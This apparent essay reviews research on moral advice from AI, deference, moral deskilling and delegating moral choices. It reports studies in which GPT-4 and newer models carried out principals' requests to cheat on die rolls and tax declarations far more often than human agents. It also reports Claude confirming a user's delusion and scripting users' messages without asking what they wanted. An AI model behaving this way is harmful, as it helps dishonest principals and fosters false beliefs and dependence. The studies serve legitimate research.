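Now suppose she is 90% sure that she should keep quiet about the hotel, and the advisor recommends telling. Under preemption, she drops her own reasons, puts the chance that she should tell at 80%, and tells. Under the total-evidence view, she starts with odds of 1 to 9 in favour of telling. An advisor that is right 80% of the time is four times as likely to recommend telling when telling is right as when it is wrong, so the odds become 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%, and she keeps quiet. If she had been undecided, both rules would have led her to tell.

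The calculation assumes that her reasons are independent of the advisor's. If she told it everything she knew and it took all of that into account, weighing her reasons again would count them twice. The calculation also assumes that she is more likely to be right when she feels sure. If she were right 70% of the time whether she felt sure or not, following the advisor only when unsure would give her 75 right answers, fewer than the 80 she would get by always following it.

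Moral advice is so hard to check that Nora can hardly test her own confidence or the advisor's record. If her friend is furious, that does not show that Nora was wrong to tell her. This is a serious problem for preemption, which requires a person to give up her own reasons because of the advisor's record.

Lange argues that preemption is riskier with AI than with human experts. People who know that a system usually does well may assume that it has already taken into account whatever they know. The system also shows none of the hesitation that might warn them that it has not. He therefore recommends deferring to a reliable system by default, except when the question lies outside the system's tested domain, there is evidence of bias or repeated error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has a reason that the system probably did not take into account.

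Nora could easily be in several of these situations at once. Nobody has shown that a chatbot gives reliable advice about other people's marriages. Nora may remember her friend saying, years ago, that she would rather not know. There is also evidence of bias. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports a study in which language models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas and tended to answer "no" more often than "yes", even when the situation was logically identical. A model with that bias might answer "no" both when Nora asks whether she should tell her friend and when she asks whether she should keep it from her.

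Lange's user defers when none of the four situations arises, so the rule is closer to preemption with exceptions than its name suggests. In the calculation above, Nora's firm conviction was enough to keep her quiet. Under Lange's rule, it would be enough only if it rested on something the advisor had missed. Lange thinks few current systems are reliable enough to count as authorities, so the default of deferring would not apply to most moral advice today.

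### What people do with moral advice

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested how people in Britain respond to moral advice from AI, using everyday dilemmas between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, a man has agreed to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. Participants marked what he should do on a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic).

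In the first study, 189 people read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice that GPT-4o had written. The researchers told some of them that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy and reliable than ChatGPT, but attributing the advice to him made no significant difference to their answers.

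The second study tested whether an adviser's record affects its influence. The 490 participants answered one of two dilemmas, chatted with a system called AdviceAI, then read its advice on the dilemma and answered again. For half of them, the researchers had instructed AdviceAI to be useless during the chat. It told one person whose teammates were not doing their share to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useless version's advice at −33 on average and the useful version's at 38. Everyone then got sensible advice on the dilemma, and it moved people's answers about as much whether they had chatted with the useless version or the useful one.

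Answers changed by 18.5 points on average, counting movement in either direction. No group answered twice without advice, so some of that change may be ordinary wavering. Ratings of the useless version also rose to about zero after the sensible advice, so some participants may have thought it had started working properly. Even so, participants gave little weight to its record. Under the track-record argument, they should look at that record, and Lange would have them check it for repeated errors.

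The third study, with 663 participants, compared kinds of justification for advice. AdviceAI had already been helpful to every participant, and it always recommended the selfish option. One group read the recommendation with good reasons, another with a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and a third with the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200. The type of justification had a medium-sized effect on how far people's answers moved (partial eta squared of 0.10).

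The recommendation without reasons moved answers 6.9 points towards selfishness, and adding good reasons did not move them significantly further. The published averages imply a shift of about ten points in the group given good reasons, so the reasons may have added a little that the study was too small to detect, but the recommendation alone produced most of the shift. Absurd reasons backfired, moving answers 6.9 points towards altruism, although the researchers had not predicted this and advise caution about it.

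Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to one piece of advice at a time, if it "seems good enough". Participants mostly denied that the recommendation had affected their answers. Krügel and colleagues also found that, in a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others, ChatGPT's advice was no more persuasive with a justification than without one. The pattern of low trust but real influence extends beyond Britain. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human advisers more than AI ones, but still tended to adjust their judgments towards the AI's advice.

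Something other than deference could explain the third study's results. The neutral restatement reminded people that the laptop would fetch $300 online, which is the main reason for selling it there. Some participants may have read the recommendation, looked at the dilemma again and found that reason more persuasive. If so, the machine prompted them to use their own judgment. A dilemma in which the reasons are harder to spot would be a better test.

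The shifts were also modest. The average answer in the good-reasons and no-reasons groups together went from 25 to 17, which is still on the altruistic side, so most people had not let the advice decide for them. But the dilemmas belonged to strangers, and participants had nothing to lose whether or not they followed the advice. Nora has to face her friend afterwards, which might make her think harder or make her more eager for someone else to decide.

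If people defer in this way, explaining a verdict may do little to keep them thinking. An assistant that asked questions instead of giving a verdict might do better, since they would have no recommendation to adopt, but none of these experiments included such an assistant.

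## Does reliance on machines weaken moral skill?

Nora asked a chatbot about one awkward marriage, and she could probably have worked out the next such problem alone. Suppose instead that she takes every hard choice to it for ten years, while a colleague who never uses one misjudges people, apologises, and does a little better the next time. Nora may make fewer mistakes than her colleague and still be the worse judge when she can't consult the chatbot. If so, she has undergone moral deskilling, the loss of skill in moral judgment through lack of practice.

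### How practice makes moral skill

Sociologists used "deskilling" to describe machinists' loss of skill when factories bought automatic machine tools. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, the philosopher Vallor (2013) applied the idea to soldiers. In 2015 she extended it to other work, including patient care.

Her argument starts from Aristotle's view that nobody is born virtuous. A child becomes honest by telling the truth repeatedly, at first by copying an honest adult. Gradually the child comes to see independently why honesty is good, and learns whom to tell, when, and how much. Virtue requires this practical knowledge, or moral skill, as well as good intentions. A well-meaning man with no sense of timing may tell a widow about her husband's debts at the funeral. But moral skill does not guarantee virtue, because a bad person could have it and use it only when it suited him.

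In Vallor's account, as Hovd (2023) summarises it in *Tools of war and virtue*, people learning moral skill need good examples, motivation, cognitive and emotional resources, and enough chances to practise. *Rituals and Machines* (2019) adds that they need feedback. If a machine takes over work in which people used to practise, they will practise less, so some will lose the skill and others will never acquire it.

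People who never develop moral skill may be easier to overlook than those who lose it. A nurse with thirty years' experience might stay skilled at caring for patients long after her hospital buys robot carers, while a trainee who starts that year might never learn how. The problem might not show on the ward until the older nurse retires.

Vallor treats deskilling as an empirical question about each use of a technology, and she does not conclude that hospitals should avoid robots. Caring for someone takes knowledge of what they need and a feel for how to provide it, and nurses develop that feel only by working with patients. A robot that lifts heavy patients could give nurses more of this practice by leaving them more time and energy to talk to patients, while a robot that did the talking would take the practice away. Vallor notes that computers freed many office workers from filing and copying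 to do more demanding work. *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* warns that this may not happen again, because current economic and political conditions may stop automation from opening new fields for human expertise.

Airlines have faced a similar choice. According to Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, a whole flight can technically be automated, but pilots use the autopilot for the uneventful parts and handle take-off and landing themselves, so that they can still fly if the autopilot fails. People who ask chatbots for moral advice tend to hand over the hard questions instead, because they don't need advice on easy ones such as whether to rob a neighbour.

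### Evidence from doctors, pupils and drivers

Some of the best evidence that professionals can lose a skill after using AI comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. They compared only examinations that doctors performed without the system. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after.

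These were experienced doctors, so the drop looks like a loss of skill rather than a failure to learn. But the study was observational, and other things may have changed between the two periods, such as the doctors' workload. The doctors may also have grown used to help and paid less attention on days without it, which they could correct more easily than a loss of skill.

An adenoma, like a colleague who has gone quiet, is easy to miss. However, these doctors look for adenomas only at work, where the system is. Nora uses moral judgment at breakfast, on the bus and in meetings, so a chatbot would have to take over much of her life before she ran short of practice. But she might take much longer than a doctor to notice that her judgment had got worse, because a laboratory can confirm a doctor's findings but not her moral judgments.

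*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school pupils. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, others with a version that gave hints but withheld answers, and the rest with their usual books and notes.

| | Score in practice, compared with pupils without AI | Score in a later exam without AI, compared with the same pupils |
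|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 127% higher | About the same |

The ordinary chatbot resembles a moral advisor that gives verdicts, and the chatbot that gave hints resembles a Socratic one. If the results carry over, Socratic advisors would do less harm to people still learning to judge. But even the pupils who got hints did no better in the exam than pupils who had used no AI, so the experiment gives little reason to think a Socratic advisor would make its users wiser. Good hints were also much easier to write because algebra has answers that everyone accepts.

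The evidence on navigation is thinner. Landes and colleagues, in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, cite Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) for the claim that constant GPS use weakens people's sense of direction. That study tested 50 drivers but retested only 13 of them three years later. Among those 13, the drivers who had used GPS more had declined more in spatial memory.

No study appears to have followed people's moral skill over months or years of using AI. The Australian National University's *TWCF Project Description* proposes laboratory experiments on the causes of moral deskilling, in which participants would have a chance to cheat on a task. But people who cheat usually know that they are cheating, so the results might reveal more about their motives than about their judgment.

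Researchers might do better to test what people notice. They could give half of a group of new managers an AI adviser for a year, then ask all of them to read staff files without help. One file might show, without comment, that the same woman had covered every public holiday. Researchers would not have to agree on the right moral theory to count how many managers noticed this.

### If the machine judges better

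Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman fear that AI will erode phronesis, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, the ability to work out what a particular situation calls for. They think this loss would be a concern even if the machines that replaced human moral skill made better decisions than people did, as Yang discusses in *Against Moral Deference*.

When the manager of a care home decides who gets money from the hardship fund, she has to weigh a porter's sick daughter against a cook's unpaid rent, and both against requests that may come in December. No rule fully settles this. Eisikovits and Feldman argue that people become wise by making many such decisions, often at work. An automated system could award the money more fairly than she does and still deprive her of that practice, and she might then make worse decisions at home as well as at work.

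One objection is that the porter needs the money, and it seems wrong to give him a worse decision so that his manager can improve her character. Yet hospitals let trainee surgeons operate under supervision, even when the supervisor would do it better, because otherwise there would be no surgeons in thirty years. The same reasoning could justify leaving some awards to people, with a check for bad mistakes, but only if people will still need the skill later.

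Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill reduces a person's power only if the skill was integral to perceiving the world accurately, judging by her own values, or acting on them. A sailor with satellite navigation can therefore do without knowing how to navigate by the stars. Moral judgment seems to meet this condition easily, since judging by one's own values is part of the skill.

People also need moral skill to supervise the machine. A sailor who cannot navigate by the stars can still tell that his GPS is wrong when the harbour is not where it should be. A manager who can no longer tell a fair award from an unfair one has no such check, and would not notice that the system had begun to neglect the night staff. Vallor raised this problem about autonomous weapons. Supervisors should have more experience and practical wisdom than whatever they supervise, and it is unclear how people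 would gain either if machines did the fighting.

However, moral judgment involves several abilities, and some are more like star navigation than others. Ana, the clothing buyer, could safely forget which ports are notorious for confiscated passports as long as her system keeps track. It would be much worse if she stopped seeing why late wages matter to a woman whose rent is due. Sari, who let her moral enhancer decide for her, lost the motivation to act well, which a list of facts could not replace.

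Landes and colleagues add that moral skills, unlike map-reading, are valuable in themselves, so a person who gave them up could not make up for the loss by becoming a better cook. Vallor compares moral skills to craft. Many people would find it sad if nobody could make beautiful things by hand, even if machines made plenty of them, and she thinks losing moral skill would be far worse. The argument from supervision should also persuade someone who cares only about results, because somebody still has to notice when the results are bad.

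Yang is more optimistic than Eisikovits and Feldman. If machines do the tiring routine work, people can concentrate on harder questions, and they can learn whenever they disagree with a machine. Yang also argues that people have a decisive incentive to keep the final say because machines cannot bear responsibility. The point about disagreement is good, but the incentive looks weak. Staff at the benefits office stopped reading its refusals when the caseload doubled, even though they remained responsible for them.

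### Character or institution?

Hovd, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, thinks Vallor is wrong about where the loss of moral skill occurs. He takes her to assume that military virtue is a distinct kind of virtue that soldiers can learn only in war. He replies that if this were true, civilians could not judge how an army behaves, and most soldiers would see too little combat to form the right habits. He thinks military courage is ordinary courage, which a decent person can learn to apply in a new setting.

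Hovd supports his point with Vallor's own example of military virtue, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson. In 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in the Vietnamese village of Son My, in the My Lai massacre. Thompson saw what was happening and landed between fleeing villagers and the advancing troops. Hovd points out that Thompson had grown up in a family that valued integrity and denounced racism, and had been a boy scout and active in his church, so he could have learned his moral skills outside war.

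Vallor could accept much of this. A kind young doctor still has to learn how to tell a patient that he is dying, and practice with patients helps, even though she learned kindness at home. Hovd's reply is also more reassuring about weapons than about chatbots. Autonomous weapons take over what soldiers do in war and don't affect their upbringing. But people ask chatbots about their parents, friends and children, the parts of life in which Thompson seems to have learned right from wrong.

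Hovd thinks the loss is more likely to be in what institutions can do. In 1951, the NBA doubled the width of the lane in front of the basket, from 6 feet to 12. Tall stars such as George Mikan were as good as before, but their abilities counted for less. Something similar could happen to an official who is very good at sensing from a letter that a family is desperate. If a new system shows her only a score, she still has her skill but can no longer use it, and an ethics course would not help.

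For the same reason, Hovd sees little problem with ethical knowledge moving from professionals' heads into technology and procedures, as long as the institution keeps it. That seems right for much routine knowledge. If an experienced official knows that people in a certain hostel never receive their post, the office should build this into its system rather than lose the knowledge when she retires. But somebody had to notice the problem first. Procedures also do little good when the institution itself is doing wrong, as the army was at My Lai, where the villagers needed someone who could see that for himself.

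*Rituals and Machines* also questions whether individuals can solve the problem alone, because advice to choose technology more wisely exaggerates how freely people choose. It draws on the Confucian idea of *li*, the shared customs and courtesies through which people learn to treat one another well, and proposes building rituals into machines. Some people claim, for instance, that voice assistants make children rude by obeying them however they ask. An assistant that waited for a "please" would give children a little practice in manners, though they might not carry the habit over to people.

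### Delegating without losing the ability to judge

In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) asks what people would still need to learn if AI carried out every task perfectly. This imagined AI still has no right to decide which purposes to serve or who must answer for the result.

Yao worries about "capacity dissolution", in which the output stays good while people lose the ability to explain, challenge or correct it. Unlike deskilling, this can happen even while specialists keep their skills and a formal right of appeal exists. For example, an office might employ two excellent caseworkers but have nobody a refused family can reach who can explain why the rule is as it is.

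According to Yao, delegation avoids this if it meets five conditions. The right-hand column gives an invented example of how the benefits office might meet them.

| Condition | At the benefits office |
|---|---|
| People can still shape the goals | Staff and claimants can question whom the fund should help first |
| They can connect results to reasons they can use | A refused family learns which fact counted against it |
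| They can object and get a remedy | An official can reverse a refusal before the family loses its home |
| They take part in the practice | New staff decide some hard cases themselves |
| They can fall back if dependence becomes dangerous | The office can run the fund for a month without the system |

No single person has to meet all five, and they matter more when the stakes are higher. A patient does not need to understand a diagnostic system if she can ask a doctor who does. This standard is more realistic than asking everyone to keep every skill, but each person can easily assume that someone else is checking the machine.

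Meeting the conditions takes some deliberate inconvenience, which Yao calls "formative friction". A system might prompt its users to state a goal before it suggests a plan, or to compare alternatives before they accept one. Yao distinguishes this from needless paperwork and confusing appeals, which mostly burden people already short of time or money. Nora could create this friction herself by writing down what she thinks she should do before she asks the chatbot. This would give her practice and a record of how often her answers differed from the chatbot's.

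Yao offers a conceptual argument and does not test whether the five conditions preserve anyone's judgment. The experiment with the Turkish pupils suggests that a system's design can affect what people learn, but it covered only mathematics. Meeting the conditions also takes time, which is usually what an institution hoped to save. Yao observes that people often give up their judgment through a series of reasonable decisions, as when an overwhelmed office automates its first sorting of claims.

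The benefits office could have its staff decide 200 of its ten thousand claims before seeing the system's answers. They would stay in practice and learn where they and the system differ. But if they rarely disagreed with the system over a year, a manager with a tight budget would find it hard to justify the hours.

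## How do people behave when they can delegate moral choices?

The staff at the benefits office let their system take over because they had too much to do. People also delegate, less innocently, when they want something done but would rather not do it themselves. A landlord who would hate to evict a family himself may find it much easier to send an agent. Economists have studied this behaviour with human delegates for years and have recently begun similar experiments with AI systems. Other researchers have looked at what people hand over to a chatbot when nobody has set them a task.

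### Cheating without asking for it

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) measured cheating with a game that economists often use for that purpose. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each result, earning one US cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so participants earned 35 cents if they reported honestly and 60 if they reported ten sixes. The stakes were small, but cheating in this game predicts fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices.

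The first study had 597 American participants. Some reported the rolls themselves. The rest had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| How the participant reported | What cheating involved | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Entering a false number | 95% (90–98) |
| By giving the program explicit rules | Telling it, for example, to report a 1 as a 6 | About 75% (67–81) |
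| By choosing examples for it to learn from | Picking a set of examples with inflated reports | About 50% (43–60) |
| By setting a goal on a dial | Turning the dial from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% (8–19) |

A second study, with 801 participants, made delegation optional. Among those who delegated, the share who stayed honest under each kind of instruction was almost the same as in the first study. About half of the participants delegated, whichever kind of instruction they could give. Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate when they could be vague, so these participants do not seem to have looked for an excuse to cheat, although they used one when they had it.

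Köbis and colleagues explain the results by people's reluctance to think of themselves as cheats, or have others think it. This reluctance is part of why people turn down easy dishonest money. Someone who tells a program to report every 1 as a 6 has spelled out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit has said only that she would like more money. The program then picked rolls at random and changed them until the total matched her setting. She never had to decide which roll to lie about, and she could tell herself that she hadn't known exactly what the program would do.

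Ana, the clothing buyer, left her rule about late wages vague by accident, but some principals may be happy with what a machine does with a vague instruction. A less scrupulous buyer could tell her system to find the lowest prices, say nothing about who sews the clothes, and end up with shirts made by children without ever having asked for them. Köbis and colleagues give the real example of a rent-setting program that was marketed with a promise to pursue "every possible opportunity to increase price". The US Justice Department sued the company behind it. A landlord who used such a program would not have needed to contact competitors to coordinate rents.

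Only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time, close to the 15% reported. Some participants may also have stopped one notch short of accuracy without thinking of it as cheating. However, random choice can't explain how many people chose the setting at the profit end. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, in a summary of the research with the same title, says that between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial did so. That is at least 28% of everyone who used it, twice what chance would produce. The results also held when the researchers changed the labels on the dial.

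The moral discomfort of lying does not explain everything, either. Honesty fell from 95% to about 75% among people who gave explicit rules, even though they had to state the lie as plainly as anyone who cheated in person. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this. Perhaps stating a lie once as a rule feels less bad than telling it several times, or people mind a false report less when they don't make it themselves.

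### Agents that do as they are told

People now give most AI systems instructions in ordinary language. In the third study, 390 participants wrote instructions telling a human agent and a chatbot how to report rolls for them. Participants said about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, much the same as with explicit rules. One sample instruction ends "please cheat for the maximum". They did not ask for significantly more cheating from the chatbot than from the person. Ordinary language seems to make it harder than the dial does to ask for cheating without admitting it, perhaps because people have to put what they want into words.

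The behavior of human and machine agents differed much more than their instructions did. The researchers recruited 975 people to act as agents and offered them a bonus for doing what the principal intended. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 42% of the human agents complied when the principal wanted full cheating, compared with 93% for the language model GPT-4. The gap remained when the researchers gave human agents the instructions meant for machines and gave machines the instructions meant for humans, so the wording of the instructions does not explain it.

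A fourth study used a tax return instead of a die. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from a charity. Principals intended the machine to declare 83% of their income and the human agent to declare 85%. When principals wanted to declare nothing, human agents complied 26% of the time and GPT-4 complied 61% of the time.

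The human agents look a little less principled in the detailed results from Köbis and colleagues. When the principal wanted to declare nothing, people and GPT-4 refused outright equally often, declaring all the income in 35% of cases. But in another 39% of cases people declared part of the income, cheating by less than the principal wanted. GPT-4 did this in only 4%.

A human delegate who only partly complies still limits what a dishonest principal can do. A shop owner who wants his bookkeeper to hide half the takings has to ask her directly, and she might refuse, hide less than he asked, or tell someone. A machine that nearly always obeys removes this obstacle, so it gives him more control than he would have over a human delegate and takes none away.

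The researchers also tried adding warnings to the instructions. A general reminder that dishonesty is unfair did less than a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, and the ban worked best at the end of the principal's own message. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models tested, responded well to every warning in the die-roll game, while the three newer ones mostly went on cheating unless the ban came at the end of that message. Relying on bans also requires someone to foresee each kind of cheating. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the systems of late 2026 may comply much more or much less often. The findings about what people ask for are less likely to be out of date.

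After doing the task themselves and delegating it, 74% of participants in the last two studies said they would rather do it themselves next time, including most of those who had cheated. Köbis and colleagues suggest that always offering people this option could reduce dishonest delegation. That would probably help with people who cheat only because a machine makes it easy, but it would do less about people who want a dishonest delegate. In a supplementary study, participants who could choose an agent by its past reports preferred dishonest ones, and they picked fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people.

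### Ten dollars and a chatbot

The people who cheated on die rolls took money from researchers, who had given them the chance to cheat. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025), selfishness cost another participant money. The experiment used a dictator game, in which one participant got $10 and decided how much to give to a recipient, who had no say. The participant could involve ChatGPT in the decision, although this made the experiment take much longer. ChatGPT then carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a code needed for the payment.

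In an experiment by Tontrup and Sprigman, around 35% of participants involved ChatGPT, and these participants gave significantly less than the others. Any go-between puts distance between giver and recipient, which might by itself make people give less, so the researchers ran a comparison in which a program without any apparent agency followed the same steps. They conclude that people gave less because they saw ChatGPT as something that could share the responsibility.

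Participants decided for themselves whether to involve ChatGPT, and those with a more generous disposition, who would normally have given more, were significantly more likely to do so. The option therefore doesn't seem to have mainly attracted stingy people. This would make sense if the generous participants wanted relief from guilt, since involving ChatGPT made the experiment longer and someone who could keep $9 with an easy conscience would have no reason to stay for that.

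Participants who thought ChatGPT bore more of the responsibility were also more likely to have involved it. They may have involved it because they thought it could take some of the blame, or they may have decided it was partly to blame only after involving it and keeping more of the money.

### Believing what makes delegation easier

In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave participants a choice from which they had nothing to gain. By default, the researchers would give $5 to a charity to buy a mosquito net for one child. Participants could switch this to a $7 donation to a different charity, which would give vitamin A to seven children. Both treatments can save young children's lives, and the researchers actually paid one in ten of the donations. Participants could also delegate the choice to another participant or to an AI, depending on their group. If they did,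 they would never learn which charity got the money.

In surveys, people generally say they do not want machines to make moral decisions. Yet in the first experiment, 17% of those who could delegate to an AI did so, compared with 6.75% of those who could delegate to a person. In the second, with larger and more representative samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

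In the first experiment, 44% of the people who delegated to the AI wrote, when asked why, that it would make a better decision. People who delegated to a human rarely gave this reason and were more likely to say that they wanted to hand over the responsibility, though this comparison is shaky because there were only about 27 of them. Participants had little basis for trusting the AI, because the researchers had told them nothing about how it worked. It was a neural network trained only to imitate the choices of participants who had decided for themselves.

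In the second experiment, the researchers tested whether people believed in the AI because it suited them. Some participants faced a real donation and others a hypothetical one. Afterwards, everyone rated from 1 to 5 how good AI is at decisions like this.

| | Real donation | Hypothetical donation |
|---|---|---|
| Share who delegated to the AI | 29.7% | 25.9% |
| Share who delegated to a person | 15.9% | 20.7% |
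| AI's ability, rated by people who could delegate to it | 2.81 | 2.63 |
| AI's ability, rated by people who could delegate only to a person | 2.47 | 2.47 |

Making the donation real does not make an AI better at choosing charities. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the groups should have had similar opinions of AI beforehand. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people raised their opinion of the AI when a higher opinion was useful to them. "The AI will choose better" is a more respectable reason for avoiding a painful choice than "I would rather not think about it". Participants who delegated also reported feeling less responsible, and the difference was larger when they had delegated to the AI.

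The change in opinion was small, less than a fifth of a point, and even the highest average was below the middle of the scale. The experiment also does not rule out a more flattering explanation. People who face a real choice about whether to use an AI may think harder about what it can do, and some may sincerely come to think better of it.

In the second experiment, 41% of those who found the decision very difficult delegated it, compared with 17% of those who found it very easy, so it would be unfair to call everyone who delegated evasive. A woman who can't decide between a net for one child and vitamins for seven does nothing wrong by leaving the decision to something wiser. But she has no evidence that the AI is wiser, and she can't find out because she will never learn what it chose.

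### What people hand over to a chatbot

In all these experiments, researchers chose the task and offered people a delegate. Sharma and colleagues instead studied about 1.5 million conversations that people had already had with Claude, from one week in December 2025. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentic to her values, or her actions do not fit those values. A conversation is disempowering if it moves her in any of these directions.

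All three could have happened to Ben when he asked the chatbot about his brother. It might have wrongly convinced him that his brother had cheated him on purpose. It might have persuaded him to put his own peace of mind above his family, although he has never really believed it matters more. Or it might have written a cold message when he wanted a warm one.

Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what a person values or what she did afterward. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could disempower someone. They compare this to a patient's dependence on a doctor, which makes harm possible but causes none if the doctor acts in the patient's interest. Another AI model rated each conversation from "none" to "severe". The rates below come from Anthropic's summary.

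| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | How often severe cases occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | A user says that Claude's is the only ethical guidance she trusts | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | A user leaves many decisions, in different parts of her life, to Claude | About 1 in 6,000 |

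Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each kind. Rates for individual topics also differed widely from the averages. Moderate or severe potential was very rare in software development, which made up roughly 40% of the conversations, but it appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. It was also more common when users were in distress or treated Claude as an authority.

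In some of the severe cases, users returned repeatedly for the next message to send to someone they were dating. Claude supplied the words, the emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait. Some users said they couldn't think for themselves. Users had asked for this help and seldom argued with it. Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency, and says Claude went along instead of asking what they wanted.

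Claude's users can rate a conversation thumbs up or thumbs down, and conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when a user showed signs of having acted against her values or made a judgment that was not her own. The researchers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret, so the low ratings are unsurprising and are weak evidence that people learn from experience. Users who had apparently taken on false beliefs, and sometimes acted on them, still gave high ratings.

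These ratings matter because developers use people's preferences to train chatbots. Sharma and colleagues tested the kind of model that scores a chatbot's answers during training, using 360 invented conversations that invited disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common such replies were. Such training might not make the problem worse, but it would not solve it.

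The researchers found that, among more than 500,000 rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. This was partly because people talked more about personal matters, but the share also rose within those topics, and the reason for that is unclear. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or new models may have behaved differently. The rise may also mostly reflect a change in who left ratings. As Claude made fewer ordinary mistakes, fewer people would have complained about them, so troubling conversations would have made up a larger share of those rated.

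The study is also limited to one company's chatbot, and people may want different things from other chatbots. Signs of actual disempowerment were rarer than signs of potential disempowerment. The researchers found them for actions in about 1 in 5,600 conversations, for beliefs in about 1 in 2,100, and for value judgments in none. They think these figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never go back to tell Claude. But regret is not always good evidence of disempowerment, since a man may tell his ex-wife exactly what he means and regret it because she replies angrily.

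The rates of severe cases are also less precise than they look. The rating model, itself a version of Claude, came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and a one-level error can turn a moderate case into a severe one. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which has an interest in the results. They did publish an unflattering trend, along with the instructions they gave the rating model, so that others can repeat the work on other chatbots. Anthropic's claim that the great majority of Claude's influence in people's personal lives is helpful has weaker support, since the study looked for signs of harm and did not measure benefits.

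### Disowning a decision and not making one

The people in these studies gave up different things. The participant who turned the dial to profit kept her capacity, authority and control, since she knew what an honest report would be, was entitled to make one, and got the result she wanted. She tried to get rid of her responsibility, but whether anyone can do that by turning a dial is a separate question. The participants who kept more of their $10 with ChatGPT's help seem to have been doing much the same.

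It might still harm her moral capacity in the long run. A manager who always gives vague instructions to avoid knowing how his staff meet their targets could get very good at not noticing things. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether that happens.

The donors who delegated in Karlsruhe gave up more. They used their authority to pass the choice on, and so gave up both controlling which children got help and knowing which ones did. They delegated only a single choice about a few dollars, though, and could make the next one themselves.

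The users who sent one scripted message after another kept their authority and their control over what they sent, but they had largely stopped judging what to say. Mühlhoff (2026), in *From delegation to moral abdication*, argues that delegation threatens to become "moral abdication" unless people who use language models keep their independent judgment and can justify what they decide. That term seems to fit someone who asks Claude to think for her. The researchers looked at conversations one at a time, so it is harder to tell whether she has lost the ability to judge or is only failing to use it. A shy man, for example, might rely on scripts for a month and then manage without them.

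The same small change to a chatbot might help in both kinds of case. If it asked "What do you want to happen here?" before acting, the would-be cheat would have to say that she wanted a false report, and could no longer take comfort in never having asked for one. The man writing to his girlfriend would have to work out what he wanted to tell her. The question would have less effect on people willing to cheat openly, as participants did in about a quarter of the instructions in the die-roll game.

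These studies cannot show which behaviour is more common. Sharma and colleagues removed conversations in which the user seemed to have malicious intentions, reasoning that Claude should not empower such people. Their figures therefore probably exclude people who use Claude to cheat on their taxes.

### Does delegation ever improve a moral choice?

Most of these studies could hardly have found an improvement. In the die-roll game, 95% of people were honest when they reported for themselves, so delegation had little room to increase honesty. The Karlsruhe donation had no agreed right answer. The best rating Sharma and colleagues could give a conversation was "none", meaning no potential to disempower. If a father asked Claude whether he was wrong to shout at his daughter, heard that he was, and apologised to her, the conversation would at best be rated harmless. It might be rated potentially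 disempowering because Claude had judged his conduct for him.

There is some evidence that delegating to machines can help people act for the good of a group. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022) reports this effect in a dilemma where each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common fund, and everyone risks losing what they have left if the fund falls short. The paper contrasts this with an earlier experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, in which people dividing money with someone else tended to choose whichever human delegate would give away the least.

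The two games differ in more than the kind of delegate. In the dictator game, a person loses whatever she gives away, while in the group game she benefits if the fund succeeds. A program might also help because she has to choose a plan in advance and the program then sticks to it. Someone who plays for herself may get annoyed and stop paying in as soon as another player contributes too little, whereas a program can keep contributing.

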